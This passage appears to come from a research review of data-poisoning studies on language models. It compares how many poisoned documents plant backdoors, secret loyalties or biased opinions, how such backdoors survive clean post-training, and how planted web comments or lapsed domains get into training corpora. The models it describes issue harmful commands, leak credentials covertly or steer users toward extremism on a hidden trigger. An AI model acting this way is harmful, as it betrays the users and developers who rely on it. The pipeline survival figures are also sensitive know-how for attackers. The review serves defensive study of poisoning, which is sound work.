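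| Poisoned tokens | Model (parameters) | Poisoning rate by tokens | Rise in score before fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| 60,000 | 150 million | 0.001% | 4.7 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | 6.5 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 |
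| 1,040,000 | 260 million | 0.01% | 15.1 |

The other seven runs had between 2.6 million and 52 million poisoned tokens, and their scores rose by 17.6 to 20.7 points.

The 65-million-parameter model with 260,000 poisoned tokens and the 709-million model with 284,000 moved by similar amounts, although the poisoning rate was ten times lower in the larger model. The main exception is the 150-million model with 600,000 poisoned tokens, which moved by 16.0 points, while the 1.3-billion model with 520,000 moved by only 11.2. The smaller model had ten times the poisoning rate, so this pair suggests that clean text dilutes the poison to some extent. The two largest models also suggest this, because at 0.001% the 1.3-billion model had nearly twice as many poisoned tokens as the 709-million model, but the effect was the same.

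Interpolating between the tested rates gives rough values for the exponent a. The 65-million model would have needed about 390,000 poisoned tokens to move 11.1 points, while the 709-million model needed 284,000 in a corpus 11 times as large, which implies an exponent of about −0.1. The 150-million model would have needed about 230,000 to move 11.2 points, while the 1.3-billion model needed 520,000 in a corpus nine times as large, which implies an exponent of about 0.4. Both values are well below the 1 that the rate hypothesis predicts, but each combines the effects of a larger corpus and a larger model, as on the Chinchilla line. They are also imprecise because each score averages only 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies.

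At 0.1% poison, the rise was between 18.6 and 20.7 points at every model size. This is weak evidence for the rate hypothesis, because even the smallest model had 2.6 million poisoned tokens at that rate, and the effect had probably levelled off by then.

### Does contradicting text protect a model?

The poisoning rate probably matters more for opinions than for backdoors. Well-known companies appear throughout the web, so they are more like the common-phrase trigger discussed earlier than like a rare string. If a model formed its preference between two rival companies from everything it read about them, the attacker would need more poison as the corpus grew.

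Graf and colleagues found less dilution than this. One possible reason is that clean pages mention both companies but seldom say which is better, so they rarely contradict the poison. Another is that the researchers tested the pretrained models with questions in the same format as the poison. The format may have worked partly as a trigger, in which case the preference the models learned was tied to such questions. A third possibility is that clean text did dilute the poison, but larger models learned more from each example. Testing these explanations would require holding model size fixed and adding clean text that compares the same companies and reaches the opposite conclusion.

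Experiments with false facts provide some evidence that contradicting text is a weak protection. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), researchers continued the pretraining of existing models on text containing false statements. Concrete facts that appear often in ordinary text shifted more than specialised or time-specific facts, even though the models trained on the false versions equally often. If the amount of true text protected a fact, the common facts should have been the hardest to change. But the models had learned the true facts before the poison arrived, so the result may differ when true and false statements are mixed from the beginning.

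The beliefs in *Layer of Truth* also changed suddenly. When all the training data was poisoned, a visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. The effects measured by Graf and colleagues look smoother, but they are averages over many questions, and an average of many sudden changes can rise gradually. Each claim may therefore have a count threshold even if the average has none.

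### Agents that run a harmful command

Hu and colleagues tried to poison models so that they would issue a particular harmful command on a user's computer, and keep doing so after clean post-training had turned them into software agents. The models had 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same corpus of 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, or about 500,000 documents of 200 tokens each. Post-training used example conversations, human preferences and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

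The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. The stronger was a type of file path that could appear in an ordinary request, and the weaker was a rare string in text given to the agent. For each of about 1,000 test prompts, they sampled 32 responses and counted the prompt as a success if at least one contained the command. This measure is much more generous to the attacker than the ASR for a single response. For example, an agent that issued the command in 1% of independent attempts would issue it at least once in 32 attempts about 28% of the time.

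| Parameters | Stronger trigger, at least once in 32 | Stronger trigger, per response | Weaker trigger, at least once in 32 | Weaker trigger, per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These figures are averages over three seeds, and results varied a lot between seeds. With the stronger trigger, success in the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The ranges for the smallest and largest models did not overlap, so the increase with size is unlikely to be due to chance.

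The difference between the two triggers is harder to interpret. The prompts with the stronger trigger asked the agent to set something up, and the planted command is a plausible response to such a request. The prompts with the weaker trigger asked for unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed any that asked the agent to download or install something. The stronger trigger may therefore have succeeded more often partly because its test was easier. The reported controls do not include the same setup requests with an unrelated file path, which would have shown whether the path itself triggered the command.

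The way the poison was written mattered at least as much as the amount. With the stronger trigger at 4 billion parameters, documents that described the association in ordinary prose gave 92.7% success, while the same number of poisoned tokens written as sample conversations gave 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose taught the model something closer to a belief, which clean conversations did not correct, while the sample conversations taught a style of response that post-training could overwrite. A count threshold measured with one kind of document may therefore not apply to another.

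### The runs with less poison

Hu and colleagues also lowered the amount of poison in the 4-billion-parameter model, using the weaker trigger and one seed. At 0.1% poison, the command appeared for 20.0% of prompts. This seed was the most successful of the three that make up the 10.5% average. At 0.01% (50,000 documents), the command appeared for 0.8% of prompts. In the run with 2,500 documents (0.0005%), it appeared for 1.4%, and it never appeared for the same tasks without the trigger. The researchers attribute the rise from 0.8% to 1.4%, about six prompts in 1,000, to noise.

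Cutting the poison by a factor of 200 severely weakened the attack but did not eliminate it. But the corpus stayed the same size, so the count and the rate fell together. In the formula N* = c · nᵃ · Pᵇ, the comparison between model sizes is evidence that b is negative, meaning that larger models need less poison, but it provides no evidence about a.

A small supplementary set of runs did give each model a corpus in proportion to its size. They are the closest thing to a test of count against rate for this behaviour:

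| Trigger and poison count | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, 250 documents | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stronger, 2,500 documents | 0% | 0% | not run |
| Weaker, 250 documents | 0% | 0% | not run |
| Weaker, 2,500 documents | 0.1% | not run | 1.4% |
| Weaker, 50,000 documents | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

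Although 250 documents were enough to produce gibberish, they were not enough for this attack at any of the three sizes. The documents in this attack were about one-eighth as long as those of Souly and colleagues, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in theirs.

In the runs with 50,000 poisoned documents, the middle model had by far the highest success, which fits neither hypothesis. If only the count mattered, the three models should have had similar success, or the larger ones somewhat more. If only the rate mattered, the smallest model should have been the easiest to poison, because its rate was seven times that of the largest. The middle model also had higher success than the three models of its size trained on ten times as many poisoned documents, which ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. Each of the 50,000-document results comes from a single run, and differences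 between runs were clearly large enough to hide an effect of count or rate.

With the stronger trigger, poisoning the 4-billion-parameter model failed with 250 documents and succeeded with about 500,000, and nobody has reported a run in between. The count threshold for this behaviour could therefore be anywhere between those two numbers, which differ by a factor of about 2,000.

### Complicated behaviours and triggers in fine-tuning

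Fine-tuning experiments can compare simple and complicated behaviours better, because researchers can plant both in the same model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) taught models to encourage users towards extreme acts that would help a particular politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that favoured that politician. The trigger depends on what the conversation means, and the response has to suit each conversation. A backdoor with a fixed trigger reached nearly 100% success in fewer than 1,000 examples under matched conditions. This loyalty to the politician took much longer to learn and reached about 70% after training on 60,237 conversations, which included examples of when to refuse.

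They then diluted the poison with ordinary conversations. In each run, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on poisoned conversations about 48,000 times, while their share of the data fell from 12.5% to 6.25% and then 3.125%. The loyalty appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations meant to activate it, and was most frequent at the middle rate. The fourfold dilution thus made no clear difference, as the count hypothesis predicts. But the number of exposures never changed, so the experiment does not show whether 5,000 would have worked as well as 48,000. The added conversations were also of a kind that seldom concerns the politician or extreme views.

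The tool-call backdoor in *SilentCall* needed at least 750 poisoned examples, which puts it between simple backdoors and the secret loyalty. When the date given to the agent reached a certain year, the agent had to leak the user's credentials without mentioning it, while still carrying out the requested task. The models and training settings differ between these studies, so the complexity of the behaviour may explain only part of the difference in poison counts. In one combination of poisoned and clean data, the success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four seeds.

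Even a simple behaviour can require more poison if the trigger is complicated. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers made of one to ten strings, where the backdoor was meant to activate only when all of them were present. The poisoned samples ranged from 30 to 10,000 examples, with five seeds for each size. With nine strings, some seeds failed to reach the required accuracy even with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings most failed. The model has to learn to keep the backdoor inactive on inputs with nine of the ten strings, which look almost the same as triggered ones. As the trigger became more complex, a defender learning from labelled examples to recognise triggered inputs also needed more examples, about as many as the attacker.

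### Are larger models easier to poison?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, made the broadest comparison of model sizes. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned, and the models trained on it five times. The poison taught one of three things:

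- complying with harmful requests
- criticising a particular politician
- writing insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year

The last is a backdoor, while the other two have no trigger.

They scored each model's answers before and after fine-tuning and related the change to the logarithm of the number of parameters. They controlled for the poisoning rate and the model family, so the estimate came mainly from comparing larger and smaller models in the same family. After five passes, the change in score increased by 0.063 per unit of the logarithm for harmful requests, 0.040 for political bias and 0.024 for the insecure-code backdoor. The first two increases were statistically significant, but the third was not (p = 0.13). If they used the natural logarithm, the harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, would rise by about 0.15 more in a model ten times as large.

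In Google's Gemma 2 family, by contrast, larger models were less affected by the poison. Bowen and colleagues singled out this family because its results looked unusual. Selecting results this way can exaggerate a trend, so they applied a statistical correction. They still put the probability of a reversed trend at about 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for political bias. They suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually easy to poison, or that Google's training of the smaller models on the outputs of larger ones may play a part. Without Gemma 2, the increase in the poison's effect with model size was significant for all three behaviours after the first pass.

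These results come from only one dataset size, so they can't separate count from rate either. The lowest rate was 0.5%, about 3,000 times the rate that worked in the largest pretraining run. Bowen and colleagues checked whether the advantage of larger models shrank at lower rates. For harmful requests, it shrank after one pass through the data, but the difference disappeared with further training. For political bias, the pattern reversed. They caution against reading much into this, since they couldn't test lower rates.

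In fine-tuned commercial GPT models, the effect of poisoning depended heavily on the behaviour being taught. With at most 100 poisoned examples, GPT-4 and GPT-4o developed nearly the strongest political bias the scale allowed. Most of the GPT models did not learn the code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it moderately at the highest dose.

Other evidence on size is mixed. According to Bowen and colleagues, the instruction-tuning study by Wan and colleagues described earlier compared models of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The two larger models misclassified nearly all the targeted texts, while the smallest misclassified 40%. But in a second experiment, meant to degrade general performance, the largest model was the least affected. Lamerton and Roger found no effect of size. The secret loyalty appeared in 70.0% of test conversations at 1.5 billion parameters, 69.5% at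 7 billion and 70.0% at 32 billion. The smallest model may already have learned the behaviour as well as this training could teach it, because there was so much training data.

Sensitivity to poison can also change during a single training run. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) pretrained models of four sizes with gibberish or language-switching poison and measured the damage on clean text. The fitted relation between poison and damage depended on model size and changed as training progressed. The experiment measured general damage rather than backdoor success, but it is a reason for caution about describing the effect of model size with a single exponent.

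### Why two studies disagree after post-training

Studies disagree most sharply about how model size affects poisoning after post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues found that the planted behaviour was much stronger in larger models after this stage. Graf and colleagues found the reverse. After they fine-tuned their models on clean chat and safety examples for two passes, the shift in opinion had faded most in the larger ones. With 0.1% poison, the 65-million-parameter model kept 7.4 points of its 18.6-point shift, while the 709-million model kept 0.9 of 20.7 and the 1.3-billion model kept 2.6 of 19.0. The greater fading in larger models can't be due to a smaller dose, because the largest model had trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

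Graf and colleagues found the same trend with two other poison formats, question-and-answer text with less distinctive labels and text with no labels. All three formats shifted the pretrained models by 17 to 21 points at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and for each format the effect after fine-tuning was smaller in larger models. For text without labels, it was 9.0 points in the smallest model and about zero in the two largest.

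The two studies trained models of overlapping sizes, so size alone can't explain their disagreement. A trigger may help poison survive post-training, because clean post-training data contains no triggers and so does little to change how the model responds to one. An opinion without a trigger appears in answers to ordinary questions, which fine-tuning trains directly. But a trigger isn't enough, since the poison that Hu and colleagues wrote as sample conversations had one and mostly failed to survive.

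The variety of the poison may matter more. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts for each pair of companies, so at the highest dose the largest model trained on each text more than 10,000 times. Hu and colleagues generated documents on 10,000 topics in 50 styles. A larger model might memorise the wording of heavily repeated texts, which later fine-tuning would make irrelevant, while varied documents might teach it a more general association. This would fit Chang and colleagues' finding that models forget repeated passages faster than paraphrases. Neither Graf and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested this explanation by training models on repeated and varied versions of the same poison.

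The studies also measured different things. The agents had 32 chances to issue the command, so even a weak tendency could show up, while the opinion scores compared probabilities on a few dozen questions. Each trend is plausible for the behaviour it describes. For backdoors, most evidence suggests that larger models are at least as easy to poison, but the largest model in the agent experiments had only 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have.

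### Counts by behaviour, stage and model

The table lists the poison counts that worked or failed in these experiments. The counts are not directly comparable because the studies defined success differently, used documents of different lengths and made different numbers of passes through the data. Where researchers tried only one or two doses, the true threshold could be much lower than the count that worked.

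| Behaviour | Stage | Model | Poison count and result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 100 documents failed, 250 worked | Souly and colleagues |
| Switching to German after a trigger | Fine-tuning | GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 to 90 examples for 80% ASR | Souly and colleagues |
| Complying with harmful requests after a trigger | Fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 examples gave 96% ASR in one model | Souly and colleagues |
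| Insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year | Fine-tuning, five passes | GPT models | Up to 100 examples failed in most models | Bowen and colleagues |
| Leaking credentials through a tool call | Fine-tuning | Qwen3-4B | None worked below 750 examples; success common from about 1,000 | *SilentCall* |
| Secret loyalty to a politician | Fine-tuning | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | About 48,000 exposures gave 55.5% to 64.5%; no lower dose reported | Lamerton and Roger |
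| Harmful command, weaker trigger | Pretraining, then clean post-training | 4 billion parameters | 2,500 documents gave 1.4%, about 500,000 gave 10.5% on average (at least once in 32 attempts) | Hu and colleagues |
| Harmful command, stronger trigger | Pretraining, then clean post-training | 4 billion parameters | 250 documents failed, about 500,000 gave 92.7% (at least once in 32 attempts) | Hu and colleagues |
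| Preference for a company, no trigger | Pretraining | 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters | 260,000 to 520,000 tokens raised the score by 9.5 to 11.2 points; no sharp threshold | Graf and colleagues |

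## What later clean training removes

Most of the poison counts above describe models right after poisoned training ended, but developers train a model further before releasing it. After pretraining, they fine-tune it on example conversations, then usually apply preference training, which teaches it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. An attacker who got text only into the web corpus cannot influence these stages, so the backdoor has to survive training on clean data.

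If later clean training leaves a fraction r of the strength the poison built up, the attacker needs N*/r poisoned documents instead of N*. In the invented example used earlier, 250 poisoned examples raise the log-odds of the planted behaviour from −10 to 2.5, which is 92% success. If later training removes half of that gain, 250 examples give about 2% success, and the attacker needs 500 to get back to 92%. This loss raises the count threshold but does not make it depend on corpus size, as long as r is the same for small and large models. If larger models keep more of the backdoor, a threshold that was the same for all model sizes at the end of pretraining will be lower for larger models by the time of release.

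The 72 pretraining runs provide almost no information about r. Souly and colleagues scattered the poison through each whole run, so the last of 250 poisoned documents came, on average, with about 0.4% of the run left. They did not test whether the backdoor in these models would survive post-training. Their findings on decay come from smaller experiments with Pythia, Llama and GPT-3.5.

### Slow fading in continued pretraining

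The researchers resumed pretraining Pythia from the halfway point and planted the German backdoor until the model switched language on nearly every triggered prompt. They then trained it on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. They did this with three mixtures of poison, which differed in the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch and in how often poisoned batches appeared.

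The ASR fell slowly for all three backdoors, but at different speeds. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three curves, Souly and colleagues declined to draw conclusions about what makes a backdoor durable. The curves do show a weakness of ASR as a measure. All three backdoors were at almost 100% when clean training began, and ASR cannot distinguish a backdoor that has just reached that level from a stronger one.

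In another run, the researchers gave a nearly finished Pythia model five fully poisoned batches, then completed the last 1,000 or so steps of its original schedule on clean data. ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, much as Chang and colleagues found for invented facts. If that pattern continued, a very long stretch of clean training would not lower ASR much more than a fairly long one.

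This is a large extrapolation, though. Clean training in these experiments lasted for between 0.7% and about 2% of Pythia's full training run, while poison that arrived at the midpoint of a real run would be followed by some 70,000 clean steps. The run with five poisoned batches also took place at the end of the schedule, when the learning rate is lowest and forgetting is probably slowest.

Clean pretraining helped the attacker in one respect. After the five poisoned batches, the model sometimes switched to German in response to a wrong trigger that resembled the right one. Near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly during the clean steps, while the backdoor faded slowly. Souly and colleagues point out that this favours poisoning early in training, because the clean training that follows makes the backdoor harder to detect.

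### The order of fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning erased backdoors more thoroughly. In the Llama experiments, the researchers put all the poisoned requests and their matched refusals first and followed them with ordinary harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these, the ASR was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had started with. The harmless instructions included no harmful requests at all, so unrelated data was enough to wear the backdoor away. (Souly and colleagues put this at 32,000 steps, but 100,000 examples in batches of 32 make only about 3,100.)

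They also compared placements within shorter runs of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, using both a constant learning rate and one that declined steadily:

| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| All at the beginning | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |
| All at the end | Very effective from about 100 examples, ineffective with 20 | Ineffective |
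| Spread at random | Most effective | About as effective as with a constant rate |

Poison at the beginning still had some effect, since 20 examples did more there than at the end. Poison at the end has no time to fade, but by then the harmless instructions seem to have made the model harder to poison. A falling learning rate also weakens late poison. If the rate declines linearly to zero, and 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals make up the last 2% of a run, the model learns from them at about 1% of the starting rate on average.

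When poison is spread evenly through training, some of it arrives while the learning rate is still high, and some arrives so late that the model has little time to forget it. Later poisoned examples also reinforce what the model learned from earlier ones. With 100 poisoned examples in a run of 10,000, the model trains on one roughly every three batches. In the toy model described earlier, if forgetting would cut the effect of poison at the start to 5% by the end of the run, evenly spread poison would still keep 32% of its effect.

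Developers normally shuffle their data, so an attacker gets this arrangement without any effort. Someone who plants pages on the web could not choose their position in the training run anyway. Souly and colleagues rightly call random placement more plausible, but it is also the placement at which poison works best. Their thresholds therefore apply to shuffled data, and the same number of documents could fail in a run that ended with a long stretch of trusted text.

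Hu and colleagues note that recent training recipes often include a stage after most of pretraining that gives more weight to high-quality data. It is unknown whether poison persists differently through such a stage.

### Training against the planted behaviour

Training on harmless instructions is an untargeted way to remove a backdoor. Real post-training also includes examples meant to correct bad behaviour, and Souly and colleagues simulated this with their German backdoor. They used answering in German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour and prepared 2,000 examples in which a German question gets an English answer. Making such examples requires knowing the unwanted behaviour but not the trigger.

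The researchers applied the correction to two GPT-3.5 models, one trained on 90 poisoned examples out of 10,000 and the other on 180. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and 100 or more brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 30%, but not to zero. For Pythia, which had never learned to follow instructions, they tried the correction both directly and after training on 52,000 general instructions. Either way, 250 updates on the corrective examples brought the ASR almost to zero.

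Opposing examples seem far more efficient than unrelated ones at removing poisoned behaviour. About 100 of them removed most of it in GPT-3.5, while the Llama backdoor took up to 100,000 harmless instructions to erase. The models and behaviours differ, so the factor of a thousand is only a rough indication, but those differences seem unlikely to account for all of it.

These results partly conflict with the Llama runs, where the backdoor formed even though half of the harmful requests were answered with refusals. Timing probably explains the difference. While the model is still seeing poisoned examples, refusals without the trigger teach it that the trigger marks an exception. Once the poisoned examples stop, nothing reinforces the exception, and further refusals without the trigger weaken it.

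The simulation made the defender's task easier than it would be in practice, because the corrective examples targeted exactly the behaviour the researchers had planted, which a developer would have to guess. Souly and colleagues also suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service trains only a small add-on to the model, which would have confined the GPT-3.5 backdoor to relatively few weights and made it easier to overwrite. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning may be effective against backdoors, and they say they have not demonstrated an end-to-end attack, since none of theirs has survived realistic post-training. Press accounts of the 250 documents mostly left out this caveat.

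### Which backdoors have survived

Older experiments had already followed poison through a more realistic pipeline. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on helpful conversations and safe answers, then gave them preference training on the same data. They tested four behaviours, each with 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned:

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After post-training |
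|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Survived, with gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the text of the prompt, which could expose private instructions | Yes | Survived, and was stronger in larger models |
| Preferring one product to another, or believing a false comparison | No | Survived as a consistent bias |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect on safety |

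Models with the failed backdoor often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present, so they had kept some association with it and lost only the harmful compliance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had trained on a small fraction of the usual amount of text, may not have been capable enough to learn the full behaviour.

"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" tested lower poisoning rates only for the gibberish backdoor. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly survived at 0.001% (1 million tokens), but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). The 250 documents in the 2025 experiment contain 420,000 tokens, which falls between those two amounts, so a model poisoned with them could plausibly either keep producing gibberish after post-training or stop.

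The content of the later training seems to explain much of the pattern. Safety data contains many harmful requests with safe answers, which directly oppose harmful compliance, but no ordinary dataset teaches a model to write sensibly after an unfamiliar string. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar case in fine-tuning. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough for an ASR above 90%. After clean preference training on harmlessness, the model's results with and without the trigger overlapped. By contrast, the strongest agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues, which made the model issue a harmful command, was almost unchanged by preference training on safety data (92.0% before and 91.3% after).

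This can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues erased the backdoor in Llama by training it on enough harmless instructions, which did not train it against harmful compliance.

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), which used fine-tuning to plant two kinds of backdoor in one of Anthropic's Claude models. One kind made the model write code with security flaws. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors persisted through standard post-training, especially in larger models and in models trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad. Supervised fine-tuning removed backdoors better than the other methods, mainly in smaller models, which is consistent with the simulated correction of Pythia.

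Hubinger and colleagues started with a well-established backdoor. Zhang and colleagues object that the method required large amounts of malicious data late in training, and that it is unclear whether any attacker would have such access. Their own attack on safety behaviour, planted in pretraining with realistic access, did not last. The two results are compatible, because a model that has learned a backdoor thoroughly from concentrated data can lose much of it and still misbehave. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore evidence about r and its increase with model size, but it does not show how few documents an attacker would need.

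### When clean training strengthens a backdoor

The fraction r can also exceed 1, as it did when ordinary reinforcement learning revived the nearly dormant backdoor in Zhang's experiments. The backdoor's success rate reached 40% to 98% on inputs like those in training and 13% to 30% on held-out inputs. The attacker had planted the backdoor during fine-tuning and did not tamper with the reinforcement learning.

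A developer who tested these models after fine-tuning, even with the correct trigger, would have concluded that the attack had failed. Tests could also miss poison from pretraining. In the agent experiments of Hu and colleagues, attack success was low in the pretrained models and rose only when clean fine-tuning taught them the format of a conversation. A poison count that looks too small at one stage may therefore be large enough for the finished model, and one that looks large enough may be too small.

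### A constant count after post-training

To test whether the poison count stays constant in a released model, one experiment must combine a fixed number of poisoned documents, corpora of different sizes and realistic post-training. Souly and colleagues used fixed counts and increasingly large corpora but not realistic post-training. Zhang and colleagues included realistic post-training but trained every model on 100 billion tokens, as did Hu and colleagues in their main experiments.

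Only the small supplementary set of agent runs combined all three, with corpora from 15 billion to 100 billion tokens. These runs did not settle the question, because almost no attacks survived with 250 or 2,500 poisoned documents and the single runs with 50,000 were too erratic to interpret. When nearly every attack fails, an experiment can show that a given count is too small but not whether the threshold changes with corpus size.

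Gibberish would be a better behaviour for the test. Its threshold was roughly the same across model sizes at the end of pretraining, and it is known to survive post-training at a somewhat higher dose. Post-training takes little compute compared with pretraining, so running the 72 existing models through the same post-training pipeline would give a first estimate of r at four model sizes. If 250 documents no longer worked but 500 did at every size, the count hypothesis would still hold, with a higher threshold.

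Such a test would still stop at 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues, whose largest model had 4 billion, expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, and call the relation between persistence and scale "the most consequential open question". The developers of the largest models could answer it. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own pretraining runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones remain at the end of the pipeline. A developer who did this in successive models could keep the number of poisoned documents fixed as the corpus grew.

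## From a web page to the training corpus

The threshold of 250 documents applies to the final corpus, but an attacker who plants text on the web cannot add it to the corpus directly. A crawler has to fetch the page, software has to extract its text, and the text has to pass the developer's filters. If each planted text has probability p of being included, the attacker must plant about N*/p texts to get N* of them into the corpus.

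The same relation is useful to a developer, because a processing step that drops half of all planted texts doubles the number an attacker must plant, whatever the size of the corpus. But safety depends on how many poisoned documents remain after processing, and nobody can count those without knowing what the poison looks like.

### The chance that a planted comment survives

Graf and colleagues, who poisoned models' opinions of rival companies, also estimated p for text planted in the public comment sections of other people's websites. They multiplied the share of pages that carry comments, the share of planted comments that survive text extraction, and the share of extracted comments that survive filtering.

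For the first number they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in many training corpora. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. They posted nothing on live sites. Instead they took archived pages, replaced the existing comments with short poisoned questions and answers, and ran the pages through the published tools behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The last column of the table applies their rates to 190,000 pages:

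| Step | Share that passes | Pages left from 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% | 6,500 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,600 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes a quality classifier | 47.1% | 250 |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the whole chain passes about 0.13%. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus therefore has to try roughly 190,000 pages. Of those pages, 96.6% have no comments and require no work, so the attacker would place only about 6,500 comments.

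In other respects the estimate overstates the attacker's chances. It assumes that anyone can post on every page with comments, but in a separate count by the same researchers, only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages (23%) accepted comments from people without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages and the other rates stayed the same, the number of tries would rise to about 820,000. An archived page also doesn't show whether the site blocks spam, and a moderator may delete a comment before a crawler arrives. The crawler had already fetched every page in the sample, but an attacker can't be sure that a given page will be in the next crawl.

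The filters removed most of the poisoned pages, but usually because of the pages' other contents. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned ones. This would also explain why survival did not rise significantly when Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters.

A bigger problem with combining the 0.13% and the 250 documents is that they come from different kinds of poison, and nobody has measured both for the same one. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 surviving comments would contain about 12,500 poisoned tokens, 3% of the amount in the original experiment. If the number of tokens matters as well as the number of documents, 190,000 tries would fall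 far short. The planted comments were also ordinary prose about rival companies, whereas the threshold of 250 was measured with gibberish.

The estimate also depends on a single open pipeline. The largest AI companies run their own crawlers and keep their filters private, so p could be higher or lower for them.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements fails as a way to get text into the training corpus, even though anyone can pay to place them on thousands of sites. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Of these slots, 92.9% were empty placeholders, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves the page before then. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most advertisements now appeared, but 75.9%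 were in sealed frames whose contents don't enter the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but advertisers hadn't written any of it.

A newer processing step can also destroy poison. Some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this by taking pages that had passed all the filters, inserting the four kinds of poison that Zhang and colleagues had used in 2024, and asking a small OpenAI model to rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

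| Poison | What had to survive | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | The repeated text | 1.0% |
| Complying with harmful requests after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Complying with harmful requests after a trigger | The harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Claim that one product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

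Rewriting is thus a strong defence against the gibberish backdoor, which has the best evidence that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough. At a 1.2% survival rate, an attacker would need about 21,000 gibberish documents at this stage to end up with 250. Rewriting is a weak defence against false claims, about two thirds of which survived in cleaner prose. It is a partial defence against the harmful requests, because the model would still be trained on the harmful answers, but mostly without the trigger meant to hide them.

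Paraphrasing protects only the text that a developer rewrites. If the original pages stay in the corpus alongside the paraphrases, their poison stays too. A paraphrasing model can easily drop rare strings, but the ordinary prose that Hu and colleagues used to plant their agent backdoor might survive rewriting much better.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Before 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether this was realistic and found two ways an attacker could do so.

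The first concerned large image collections. The maintainers of LAION-400M, for example, published web addresses and captions for about 400 million images and left each user to download the images. Some of the addresses were on domains that had since lapsed, so anyone who bought those domains could serve different images to everyone who downloaded the collection afterward. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M. Although that rate is small, it amounts to around 41,000 images. In a local simulation, replacing only 1,000 images (0.00025% of the collection) made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

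They bought some lapsed domains, served nothing from them and logged the requests. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that somebody had already used the method, and found none.

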